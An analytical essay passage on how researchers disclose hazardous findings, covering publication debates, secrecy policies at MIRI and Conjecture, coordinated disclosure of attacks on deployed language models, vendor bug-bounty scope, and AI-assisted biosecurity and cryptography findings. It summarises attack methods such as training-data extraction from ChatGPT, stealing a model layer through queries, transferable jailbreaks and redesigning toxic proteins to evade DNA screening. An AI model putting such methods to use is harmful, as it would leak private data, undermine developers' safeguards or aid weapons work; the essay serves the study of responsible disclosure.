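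Their account slightly overstates how hard the social problem is to fix. A company can require its staff to call back on a known number before they send money, and telephone companies can make it harder to fake a caller's number. Neither measure requires people to stop trusting voices. But every company has to adopt the call-back rule separately, and the rule does little for a family that gets a call from a supposed relative in trouble. The social problem is therefore still harder to fix than a software flaw, but the difference lies more in the effort required than in whether a fix is possible.

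Later experience with synthetic images supports their doubts about detection, at least in one area. In *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt found that labelling this material as AI-generated does little to reduce its harm. Offenders have little reason to label the images, which do harm even if nobody shares them. Labels can still help investigators and the staff who remove the material. This is an extreme case, and labels may do more against political fakes, where the harm depends on deceiving the viewer.

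Shevlane and Dafoe also recommended judging the family of models and methods that a paper was likely to lead to, not only what its own model could do at the time. Some people had argued that GPT-2 was no use for propaganda because its text was hard to steer. By the time Shevlane and Dafoe wrote, about a year later, newer models were becoming easier to steer.

Examples from other fields made some participants in the debate more cautious about applying software security's disclosure norms to AI. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the lock system in each building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Blaze had followed computer security's norm of publishing vulnerabilities, which works well when a fix can be distributed over the internet. Nuclear weapons differ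 even more from software, because a design for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build better defenses, such as bunkers.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in software. They based this on the kinds of systems that AI can disrupt, without a count of attacks caused or prevented. Their conclusion applies less to attacks on models that run on their developers' servers, where a fix reaches everyone at once. Software disclosure norms have since spread to research on attacking models. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) advises researchers who attack language models to notify those affected 60 to 90 days before publication. For models that anyone can download, it recommends only a best effort to alert those involved. This difference is roughly what Shevlane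 and Dafoe's framework would predict.

### More choices than publish or withhold

Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, tried to make the dispute over publication less polarised by listing researchers' options. Researchers can choose what to release, from a general description to a finished program. They can choose when to release it, for example on a fixed date, after someone else reproduces the work, or based on a review every two months of progress on defences. They can also choose who gets it, from the public to a few approved groups.

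The timing of a release matters because people rarely lose access to a capability once they have it, a pattern that has been called an "access ratchet". It had been possible to generate convincing artificial faces for over a year before websites let anyone do it instantly. After that, someone setting up a fake account no longer needed a stolen photograph, which an image search might have exposed. Delaying a release can be worthwhile even if the capability eventually spreads, as long as someone uses the time to prepare.

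Ovadya and Whittlestone acknowledged several difficulties with restricting research. Two harmless papers may be dangerous together, and a field may advance in steps so small that none of them seems worth stopping. Often the goal of the research is itself hazardous, because a program that holds a convincing conversation can comfort people or manipulate them. Groups that ignore the restrictions may also get ahead of those that follow them. Warning people has risks too, because publicity about voice cloning alerts criminals as well as pushing telephone companies to act.

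Ovadya and Whittlestone did not think individual researchers should handle all this alone. The creators of such models were deciding whom to trust with a copy, often by looking people up on Google. Ovadya and Whittlestone suggested shared systems for vetting applicants, outside experts to assess risks, and coordinating bodies modelled partly on computer emergency response teams. CERT/CC's usual first task is to find the vendor. A coordinating body for AI research would not have had that task, and for voice cloning it would have had to work out who the defenders were.

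*Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), from the Partnership on AI, made six recommendations to researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. Researchers should report more about their work, including its likely consequences and the computing power it used, and should discuss those consequences routinely. Research leaders should review risks earlier and praise people who point them out. Conferences and journals should check whether a paper discusses its consequences properly, and should set up a separate review to decide whether a risky paper needs changes, restricted access to its code or delayed publication.

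The separate review was sensible. If the same reviewers graded a paper on how honestly it discussed risks and then rejected it because of those risks, researchers would learn to leave out the worst ones. The Partnership on AI also recognized that a thorough discussion of misuse could serve as a guide for criminals. It suggested removing parts of such discussions before publication and withholding a paper only in rare cases.

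Enforcement was a larger problem. AI researchers often post papers and code online without waiting for a conference, so a paper may already be public when a reviewer sees it. The Partnership on AI considered an advisory body like the American board that reviews dangerous biology research, but noted that the board has authority in only one country. The board had once recommended cutting parts of some research, then reversed itself after seeing a revised version, so nobody learned whether the scientists would have complied.

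### Secrecy by default

Some organisations working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had already written stricter rules for themselves. They worried mainly that their insights would help others build powerful AI before anyone knew how to control it, and less that a criminal would misuse a particular tool.

In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Nate Soares explained in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that MIRI would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. He gave no date by which MIRI would reconsider, and said that delays might be very long.

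Soares used two comparisons to show why the danger was hard to judge. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds, makes results more reliable but does not make computers faster. If MIRI's ideas were like that, it should spread them widely. Probability theory alone is not enough to recognise a picture of a cat, but it helped people develop the programs that can. An insight like that might take years to show its effects, and by then nobody could withdraw it.

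Soares also had reasons for keeping research private that were unrelated to its dangers. MIRI thought that its half-finished ideas were of little use to outsiders and took a long time to explain. Its researchers reported that they thought more freely in closed meetings because they didn't have to judge first whether an idea was safe. Soares expected the policy to make recruitment, collaboration, getting outside feedback and fundraising substantially harder, but thought it would speed up the research overall.

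As far as outsiders can tell, that prediction did not come true. By the time of the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, MIRI had shifted from technical research to policy and public outreach, and its leaders felt their past alignment research had failed. The problem may simply have been too hard, so this doesn't show that secrecy was to blame. But the policy makes the cause difficult to determine, because other researchers could not check most of the work or try to continue it.

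Conjecture, an AI alignment company, published a more detailed set of rules in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). Each project was secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, while members of named groups could know about a private one. The rules covered methods for training AI faster, and even Conjecture's interest in a method someone else had published, because revealing that interest would draw attention to the method.

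Conjecture justified the lists with the same arithmetic that CERT/CC applies to embargoes. If 30 people are each 95% likely to keep all the company's secrets, the chance that nobody leaks is only about 21%. Connor Leahy, who ran the company, served as internal coordinator. He had access to every secret and could veto adding anyone to a list. Anyone who leaked a secret on purpose would lose their job. If Leahy came under suspicion, the next person in line would judge the case.

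Releasing a secret at Conjecture took two steps. Every project member and the coordinator had to agree to make it private. Making it public then required every member to agree again, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders and named four alignment researchers as examples.

Requiring unanimity creates the veto problem that Bostrom and colleagues described. If each of ten members has the same 5% chance of error, at least one will block a worthwhile publication about 40% of the time. Conjecture deliberately leaned towards secrecy because it thought a leak might be catastrophic and knew it could not take back anything it published.

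| | Who may know | Who decides on release | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVD through CERT/CC | affected vendors and others who can help | the coordinator, after consulting finder and vendor | 45 days by default |
| MIRI, 2018 | people inside MIRI by default | MIRI | no date |
| Conjecture, 2022 | a written list or named groups | all project members, with the coordinator or outside advisers | no date |

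CVD assumes that the public will eventually learn of the flaw, so anyone who wants a longer delay has to justify it. MIRI and Conjecture instead put the burden of justification on the person who wanted to publish, with good reason: a software flaw becomes much less dangerous once users install the patch, but no patch stops a faster training method from being useful. A fixed 90-day delay would have been arbitrary unless someone was using the time to prepare a defence.

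The lack of an outside coordinator is harder to defend. CERT/CC is independent of both the finder and the vendor, whereas MIRI and Conjecture each judged their own secrets. Conjecture's outside advisers would have helped, but they would have seen a project only after its members had agreed to release it, so they could have blocked publication but not demanded it. Neither organisation set a date for reconsidering each secret; Conjecture's quarterly reviews covered the policy and the lists of people. Ovadya and Whittlestone's regular reviews would have allowed such reconsideration without any promise to publish.

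### Scrutiny and power

Critics of secrecy could point to the long experience of computer security. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, argue that systems improve when outsiders look for weaknesses, developers listen, and everyone can learn from the published results. They trace the idea to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military communication system should remain secure even if the enemy captures it. They grant that hiding a design may slow an attacker, but argue that people who rely on secrecy tend to miss their own mistakes.

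This is a strong argument for openness about safeguards and about claims that a model is safe, but it is weaker for the cases that worried Shevlane and Dafoe. Kerckhoffs was writing about people who hide how their own defence works, whereas a voice-cloning program is a tool for attacking others, and publishing it does not expose a flaw that its creators can repair. The argument applies to MIRI for a different reason, which is that a research group that keeps its reasoning secret can be wrong for years because nobody outside it can point out the mistake.

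Partial access addresses part of this problem. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers let people use a model on the developers' servers without giving them a copy, so that outsiders can study what it does while the developers limit misuse. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a ladder of four disclosure levels that separates the evidence for a claim from material that would help someone misuse the technology. Both proposals suit experiments on a model better than they suit MIRI's theoretical work, where the evidence and the hazardous idea may be the same thing.

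In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) worried that restricting publication would give a few rich laboratories and countries disproportionate control over AI. A company that says a result is too dangerous to publish may also be protecting a trade secret, and the Partnership on AI admitted that outsiders find it hard to tell. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggested that legitimate institutions could make these decisions under established procedures, so that laboratories could not use the risk of misuse as an excuse for withholding research.

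The reply depends on institutions that hardly existed in 2019. Structured access does not provide them, because the developer still chooses who gets access. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that such programmes could deepen existing inequalities between researchers, and recommends standard rules for granting access, perhaps set by a public body. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reports that people working on open-source AI were still divided, with some treating openness as mandatory and others thinking that responsible openness required selective limits.

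## Reporting flaws in deployed models, 2023 to 2025

The institutions that Whittlestone and Ovadya had hoped for still barely existed when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But unlike in the argument over GPT-2, people who found flaws in ChatGPT had a vendor to notify. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and could change it for every user at once. Within a year, researchers were sending AI companies private reports and giving them 90 days to respond.

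Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind was working on an unrelated paper on 11 July 2023 when he noticed ChatGPT responding very strangely to an odd request, according to his team's post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. The team did not understand the response until 31 July. They then found that ChatGPT was repeating long passages of its training data, the text from which a model learns. They sent OpenAI a draft paper on 30 August and published it on 28 November, exactly 90 days later. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) reported extracting more than 10,000 such passages with about $200 worth of queries. Some of the output contained personal information about dozens of people.

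OpenAI's 90 days began 50 days after Nasr first saw the behaviour, and by then other people had seen it too. In early August several researchers came across it independently, and at least one posted about it publicly, without realising that the text was training data. Engineers at Dropbox had found a related behaviour in April and published an account of it that summer, according to *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024). So the embargo kept only the significance of the behaviour secret, which in Bostrom's terms guarded against an attention hazard.

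Nasr and colleagues believed that, of the commercial models they had tested, their attack worked only on ChatGPT, so only OpenAI needed time to respond. They also sent drafts to the makers of the downloadable models in their study, including Meta's LLaMA, which leaked training data under older methods. The flaw affected somewhat more models than they had thought. In January 2024 Breitenbach and Wood got a variant to work on GPT-4, a more capable OpenAI model, and reported that the attack also worked on many popular open models.

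Some of the same researchers worked much more closely with vendors on their next disclosure. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that a customer could recover one layer of a commercial model, a small part of the numbers that make it up, just by sending queries. The layer had no immediate practical use, but it revealed the model's width, which developers were keeping secret. In a web post with the same title (2024), the team wrote that they had thought of the method in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several others in case a variant worked there. Google changed its service after about 90 days, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the paper came out that month.

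OpenAI cooperated closely with this work. One of the fourteen authors worked there, although nine worked at Google DeepMind, a competitor. OpenAI gave permission before the team extracted anything and later confirmed the results. The team withheld the size of the GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request and deleted the data it had taken, but it published the sizes of three older models that OpenAI had withdrawn. This was a form of limited disclosure, but the team published its method and withheld a trade secret, whereas 8lgm had announced SCO's flaws and withheld the exploits.

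Carlini and colleagues defended publication with the familiar arguments that the flaw existed whether or not they reported it and that attackers were likely to find it too. They had better evidence for the second argument than most finders do, because Finlayson and colleagues had discovered the same flaw at about the same time. This shows that rediscovery can be quick, but because the second team was also honest, it doesn't show that any attacker had found the flaw.

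Some researchers gave vendors less than three months' notice. Andy Zou and colleagues published a paper on 27 July 2023 about jailbreaks that transfer from one developer's model to another's. Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that they had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI earlier that week. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #17*, they also told Meta.

### What it means to fix a model

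A vendor that receives a report about ordinary software can usually find the faulty code and rewrite it. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and developers can seldom identify the few that cause a bad answer. Nasr's team therefore distinguished between patching an exploit and fixing a vulnerability. The exploit was a particular kind of request, and the vulnerability was that ChatGPT had memorised much of its training data and could reveal some of it in response to an unusual request. A developer can block the request fairly easily, but a different one may have the same effect.

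Retraining comes closest to a real fix. The developer trains the model again on different data or, more cheaply, gives it extra training on examples of the desired behaviour. This takes time and may change the model in unintended ways. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) also warn that a problem solved in one version may return in a later one. They want vendors to keep the evidence from every accepted report and periodically test the model against it.

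Instead of changing the model, a developer can add a classifier that checks requests or answers and stops those that look dangerous. This is quicker, but if attacks are rare, most of the classifier's mistakes will be harmless requests that it stops. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. A classifier that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly stops 0.5% of everything else will stop 95 attacks and about 5,000 harmless requests, so more than 98% of the requests it stops will be harmless. An attacker who can try 20 different wordings, each with an independent 5% chance of getting through, will succeed about 64% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer can ban someone who keeps trying, but a classifier that stops 95% of attempts may still stop far fewer than 95% of attackers.

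OpenAI's response to the extraction paper was narrower still. 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had begun flagging the researchers' request as a violation of its terms. Around the time of publication, OpenAI also began to filter such requests, but the filter missed close variants. Breitenbach and Wood of Dropbox reported the gap on 24 January 2024. OpenAI asked them to wait 90 days before publishing, but it had widened the filter by 29 January and let Dropbox publish early, in March.

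Five days is much shorter than the average of 52 days that Project Zero recorded for software flaws reported in 2021. OpenAI also had no patch gap. But the comparison makes OpenAI's response look better than it was, because a software vendor's fix usually removes the flaw, whereas OpenAI had blocked only the variants reported to it.

The remaining option is to withdraw the feature that makes an attack possible. After the model-stealing report, Google and OpenAI limited customers' ability to use two technical settings together. This left the attack possible but made it about ten times more expensive. The team had estimated that taking the whole layer from one GPT-3.5 model would cost up to $2,000. The change would raise that to about $20,000, which might deter a hobbyist but would be unlikely to deter a rival company. Anthropic did not need to make a change because it had never offered one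 of the settings.

Customers lost some ordinary uses of the settings. One setting, logit bias, made chosen words more or less likely to appear, and people had used it to keep answers in a required format or to imitate the effects of extra training. In a thread on OpenAI's forum called *Logit_bias does not work now*, customers worked out that something had changed on 3 March, and one asked for a workaround.

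Carlini and colleagues considered other defences, and most of them had drawbacks too. Adding random noise to the model's output would make it less useful. Limiting how often customers could use a setting would require tracking everyone's queries, which threatens their privacy. Software that looks for suspicious patterns of queries is often easy to evade. With most software patches, the main inconvenience to users is installing them, but fixing a model often removes something that people were using. A developer may therefore reasonably decide that a minor flaw is not worth fixing.

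The developer cannot impose any of these remedies on people who have already downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. How much this matters depends on whom the flaw harms. A company that runs a downloaded model for its own customers does not want it to leak data, so it has good reason to install a corrected version or, as Breitenbach and Wood advise, to build its own defences. But someone who downloaded a model to get help with a crime has no reason to replace it with one that refuses, so the patch gap never closes for jailbreaks of downloaded models.

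### Which problems count as flaws

The CVE catalogue covers weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Many complaints about AI models don't fit this definition. A recruitment model that marks down women's applications may do serious harm without anyone attacking it. Even attacks on models have fitted the catalogue badly. In 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber found a way to get malicious programs past Cylance's antivirus product, which relied on machine learning. CERT/CC published a note about the flaw, but it never received a CVE number. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues knew of only two CVE entries for machine-learning systems.

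Coordinated flaw disclosure is a proposed version of coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) for AI. The proposal defines a flaw as any unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". For this definition to work, the developer has to publish a detailed model card describing what the model is for, how well it should perform, and which known problems the developer does not expect to solve within a year. A finder then submits examples of the model's behaviour and explains how they contradict the card. The developer checks the examples and accepts or rejects the report. The finder can appeal a rejection to an independent panel.

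The panel is the largest departure from CVD. When a software vendor wrongly denies a flaw, the finder can publish working code so that others can check. This is harder with a model, because everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. Suppose a developer promises in its card that the model will give a harmful answer to no more than 1 in 1,000 medical questions. A finder with a single harmful answer has shown nothing about the rate. If she asks 1,000 typical questions and gets five harmful answers, she has a strong case, because a model with the promised rate would give five or more only about 0.4% of the time. But if she asked 5,000 questions and reported only the worst 1,000, five harmful answers would be expected at that rate. A panel could ask to see all the questions, and could also examine confidential data that the developer would not show to the finder.

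This process is less necessary for jailbreaks. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, where one missed message is an ordinary error but an easy method for getting any message through deserves a report. A reliable jailbreak is like that method, and a developer can confirm it by trying it.

A weakness of the proposal is that the developer writes the card. Cattell and colleagues note that Mistral, a French AI company, had released a basic model with a sparse card because it meant others to build the model into larger systems. This excluded many flaws that a finder could have reported under a fuller card. A developer that wants fewer reports could therefore promise less. To prevent this, the proposal also covers any sufficiently common use of a model, whether or not the developer intended it. But somebody would have to measure how people use the model, and developers hold most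 of that information. Cattell and colleagues planned to try out the process at the hacker convention DEF CON in August 2024.

*Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems* (2024), from the Software Engineering Institute, drew on AI cases that CERT/CC had coordinated. It treated AI systems as software, for which the existing disclosure process needed to be adapted but not replaced. This approach suits the many reports about ordinary code around a model, such as the libraries developers use to build and run it, but is less helpful for a problem like bias in a recruitment model.

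Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, also preferred the broad word "flaw" but paid more attention to problems that several developers share. They called for standard report forms, disclosure programmes with a wide scope, and a central body that would pass each report to every developer whose model might be affected. That body would have a role much like CERT/CC's when a software vulnerability affects many vendors. More people would also know about a flaw before it was fixed, although far fewer companies train advanced models than used Log4j.

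In *From Bugs to Bypasses* (2025), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) asked a narrower question: whether public reporting programmes, like those for software flaws, could help developers find ways around their models' safeguards. They thought such programmes could help if developers said clearly what they wanted people to find, dealt with the weaknesses their own staff could find before inviting outsiders, and made reports easy to track and reproduce. They warned that having such a programme does not make a model safe. Because they considered only safeguards, they could avoid the question of what a model is for, which Cattell and colleagues needed a model card and a panel to settle. However, this focus also leaves most bias and inaccuracy outside such a programme.

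### What vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors handled reports of flaws. They took the vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market research company, and searched for each one's disclosure policy. They found no way to report a flaw to 96 of them, or 36%. About 40% ran a bug bounty, and most of the others that took reports did so without paying for them. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that provide models, about half mentioned AI flaws and only 8% lacked a channel for reports.

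Piao and colleagues then counted how many of these policies accepted or excluded particular AI problems. The table gives some of their results. Prompt injection means inserting text into a model's input that the model wrongly treats as instructions.

| Problem | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Theft of the model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
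| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but vendors clearly prefer reports of problems that resemble ordinary security flaws. Some excluded other problems, saying that the behaviour was expected, had no measurable effect on security, or could not be reproduced consistently. OpenAI wrote that safety problems in a model were not individual flaws that it could fix directly. Google wrote that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely might be infeasible.

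Google's point about the session makes sense if the purpose of security is to protect one customer from another. It doesn't work for the most serious jailbreaks, because if one helped a user make a nerve agent, the victims would be outside the session. The point about feasibility is better, since a bounty for something that any patient person can find would be expensive and might teach the developer little. A developer can avoid this problem by paying only for the jailbreaks it cares about most. Anthropic had already expanded its bug bounty to its safeguards, with a focus on universal jailbreaks.

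Piao and colleagues mainly discuss whether AI flaws need their own policies. One answer is that they don't, because a vendor should fix a leak of customers' data whether the attacker used a flaw in a database or tricked a model. On this view, what is new is that people expect AI companies to prevent harm as well as break-ins, whereas nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting abusive letters. Piao and colleagues find some support for this answer in the fact that 82% of vendors had no AI-specific rules.

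That is weak support, because 96 of those 216 vendors had no disclosure policy, and their silence looks more like neglect than a considered view. A vendor may also be willing to fix AI flaws that its policy doesn't mention. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had fixed some even though its policy did not mention them.

The argument for separate rules is that AI flaws call for different people and different remedies. Several vendors already sent reports of AI flaws to a separate address, and four had their own severity ratings for them. Piao and colleagues also examined 320 reported incidents involving the vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The true share is probably lower than 41%, because the incidents came largely from news stories, which tend to miss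 quiet technical attacks. Even so, someone who finds one of these problems will usually have nowhere to report it. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track such problems through a separate safety channel, even if they don't treat them as security flaws.

I find the case for a separate channel fairly convincing for jailbreaks and harmful output. I think one is unnecessary for leaks and thefts, which existing policies already cover. A company that builds its product on someone else's model may receive a report about a flaw it cannot fix. Piao and colleagues suggest that it either pass the report on or tell finders whose model it uses.

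### Legal exposure

Carlini and colleagues tested only five commercial models because they could not get advance permission to attack any others. A vendor can therefore limit what outsiders learn about its product by refusing permission. Researchers who go ahead anyway may be breaking the company's terms of use and could lose their accounts. They may also worry about computer intrusion laws, which legislators wrote to address break-ins and which fit poorly when someone only types an unusual request into a chatbot.

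Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked developers for both a legal safe harbour, which rules out lawsuits, and a technical one, which rules out suspending researchers' accounts. The technical one matters more for AI than for most software, because researchers can often test a program on their own computers without the vendor's permission, but they need an account to test a model that runs only on the developer's servers.

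One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers let independent bodies, such as universities, vet researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a fair way to appeal. Vetting in advance works for academics but would exclude many of the amateurs software security has long relied on. Anyone could appeal, but only after losing access.

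Piao and colleagues found that by 2025, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws contained some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. Together, these made up about 54 vendors, or a fifth of the whole sample. If a safe harbour covers only the kinds of testing that the policy invites, a researcher who reports a jailbreak to a vendor that excludes jailbreaks may have no protection. Many vendors also told researchers to obey all applicable laws, but few named any. A company can promise only what it will do itself, so its safe harbour doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies.

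Legislation could go further, but recent American state bills have not. Disclose.io (2026), in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, reviewed ten bills on advanced AI from seven states. Four of them, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut, had become law by August 2026. Disclose.io campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, but it acknowledges that none of the bills creates an offence for researchers or makes them liable. The bills require large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, but none has a safe harbour for people who use an advanced model in authorised security work, such as testing a company's network at its request.

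Disclose.io worries that developers will respond by refusing more requests from such people. A request to find a way into a network looks much the same whether or not the network's owner has agreed, and a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks gives developers another reason to refuse. Disclose.io presents this as an inference, and developers were refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills. The bills that define a catastrophe by its toll set the threshold at more than 25, 50 or 100 casualties, or in most cases a billion dollars in damage. No ordinary security test would approach these levels, but Disclose.io fears that developers will restrict any ability that could in theory lead to such a disaster.

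Connecticut's law partly addresses this by defining a cyberattack as unauthorised access, which excludes authorised tests. A safe harbour would go further by forbidding the developer to treat the test as misuse. Even that would protect only people who use a model to examine someone else's system. A researcher who gets past the model's own safeguards to report the weakness would still depend on the developer's promise.

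## Hazardous findings that no single vendor can fix, 2022 to 2026

In 2021, Fabio Urbina and his colleagues found that their company's program for designing medicines could also design poisons. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot knows which developer to tell, but Urbina's team had no equivalent developer to notify. They presented the result at a conference on arms control. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* says that an invitation to the conference often prompts speakers to think about how others might misuse their work.

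The program proposed new molecules and scored them, with a penalty for predicted toxicity. The team turned the penalty into a reward. In under six hours the program generated tens of thousands of candidates, none of which the team made. They included VX, one of the deadliest known nerve agents, and new molecules it predicted to be even deadlier.

Urbina and colleagues published the experiment in 2022 as a warning, in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*. They explained the reversal and described the results, but withheld operational details. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design program. It did not show that any of the new molecules was as toxic as predicted. Some chemists were also less alarmed because a would-be poisoner can already choose from several known nerve agents, and the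 hard part is making and delivering them. If these chemists are right, publication did less harm than it might seem, but the warning was also less urgent.

The withheld details probably mattered less than the published idea. The team had used public data, and a chemist who already ran a similar program could reverse its scoring without the list of molecules. The list would mainly have helped people who could make a molecule but not run such a program, the kind of gap Shevlane and Dafoe told researchers to look for.

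A private warning would have been useful only if the recipient could act on it. The company could restrict access to its own program, but not to the public data or everyone else's programs. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* considers hiding the more dangerous data that such programs learn from. This could help with new measurements, but people have already copied the old ones. Nobody was preparing a fix, so a disclosure deadline would have had no purpose, and the team's only real choice was how much detail to publish.

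### A patch for DNA screening

Biologists who need a gene usually order it from a company that manufactures DNA. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes how many of these companies check orders before filling them. They compare the DNA and the protein it encodes with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and they review close matches further. They also check who the customer is and whether the stated purpose makes sense.

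This screening looks for similar sequences, but a protein's function depends largely on its shape. AI programs can now design a protein with nearly the same shape as a known one but a very different sequence. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested whether screening would catch such proteins, and reported the results in *Science* in October 2025. Working only on computers, they used openly available design programs to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern. They found that four of the screening programs DNA companies use could not reliably detect these versions.

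The more a version of a protein differs from the original, the harder it is to recognise, but the more likely it is to have stopped working. It does not matter if a screening program misses proteins that no longer work. Wittmann's team therefore used computer predictions to pick out the versions most likely to still work, and judged the screening mainly on those.

Wittmann and Horvitz, at Microsoft, treated the result as a security flaw. They privately told the makers of screening programs about it and worked with them on patches. The patched programs caught, on average, about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The project began in 2023, and the team first described it publicly in a preprint in December 2024. The work therefore stayed secret for much longer than the 90 days usual for software, although that time included inventing the test as well as waiting for the patches.

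Of these cases, this one is the closest to CVD, because only a few organisations made the screening programs and the team could find them all. Many of them are still involved. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) returns to the problem, with co-authors from two large DNA manufacturers, an industry consortium and several companies that develop screening software. The manufacturers also had good reason to cooperate, since none would want to have supplied the DNA for an attack.

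The patch reduced the problem but did not remove it. The 97% figure depends on predictions of which proteins would work, and *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* notes that researchers have confirmed the function of only some redesigned proteins in the laboratory. The remaining 3% is a share of sequences, not attackers, and one attacker can try many sequences, much as they can try many wordings on a chatbot's classifier. Repeated alarms should draw attention to a customer who does this, which is one reason companies still need to check who is ordering.

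A patch also doesn't help at a company that does not screen. Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the European Union have issued guidance or proposed laws on screening, but an attacker can look for a supplier elsewhere. Design programs will also improve. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes that screening should predict what a protein does instead of relying on sequence similarity, starting with toxins, which are the easiest case. Relatively few of the enormous number of possible sequences fold into something that works, so a program might learn to recognise the dangerous ones. Such a program would replace the present method, much as a new encryption standard replaces an old one.

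Wittmann's team still had to decide what to do with the altered sequences and some of the code. Other scientists needed this material to check the work, but it could also show someone how to get past an unpatched screening program. The team gave it to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, which sorts it into tiers by how dangerous it is. Applicants have to explain who they are and what they want the data for. If IBBIS approves them, they sign an agreement that restricts how they use the data and whether they can pass it on.

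Tiered access addresses one of the main weaknesses in the secrecy rules at MIRI and Conjecture, which each judged their own secrets, by having someone other than the finder decide who may see the evidence. IBBIS is not fully independent, since its staff have worked on the research, but it does not sell DNA or design proteins. The arrangement sets no publication date, though it provides for releasing material that is no longer dangerous and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. A fixed deadline would make little sense for sequences that could remain useful to an attacker for decades. The disadvantage of having no deadline is that a rejected applicant cannot simply wait for publication.

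### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography protects messages and proves who signed them by relying on mathematical problems that are thought to be hard. A company can patch a mistake in its own program, but a weakness in the mathematics affects everyone who uses the method. They have to replace it, and often both ends of a connection have to support the replacement. The usefulness of a private warning therefore depends on how many people already use the method.

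A flaw is easiest to handle when it is in a method that nobody has adopted. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that the American standards institute NIST was considering. An AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, recovered keys good enough to forge signatures in two HAWK challenges within a few hours on one server. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), another team using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 independently attacked the scheme with a different mathematical method. HAWK had no users to protect, and NIST could still decline to adopt it but needed the details to do so.

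RSA, a widely used method for encryption and signatures, would fail if someone could split a very large number into its prime factors. NIST has long told people not to sign with 1,024-bit RSA keys, though some old systems still do. In November 2026, Google DeepMind and academic cryptographers published two papers on attacking such keys.

One paper reduced the computation needed to forge an RSA signature without finding the key. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that two AI agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code and ran the attack in 3.2 days on as many as 300,000 processor cores. The computation required fell from 1,380 core-years to 391. The reduction came mainly from better code and organisation, as the basic attack was already public. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* had covered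 it in September.

The attack is hard to carry out because the attacker must first get the device that holds the key to sign about four billion chosen inputs. DeepMind tested it on a software imitation of such a device. Someone who runs a real one can limit who may use it, or make it compute a fingerprint of each message itself, in which case the attack as described does not work. These operators could have acted on a private warning, but nobody has a list of them.

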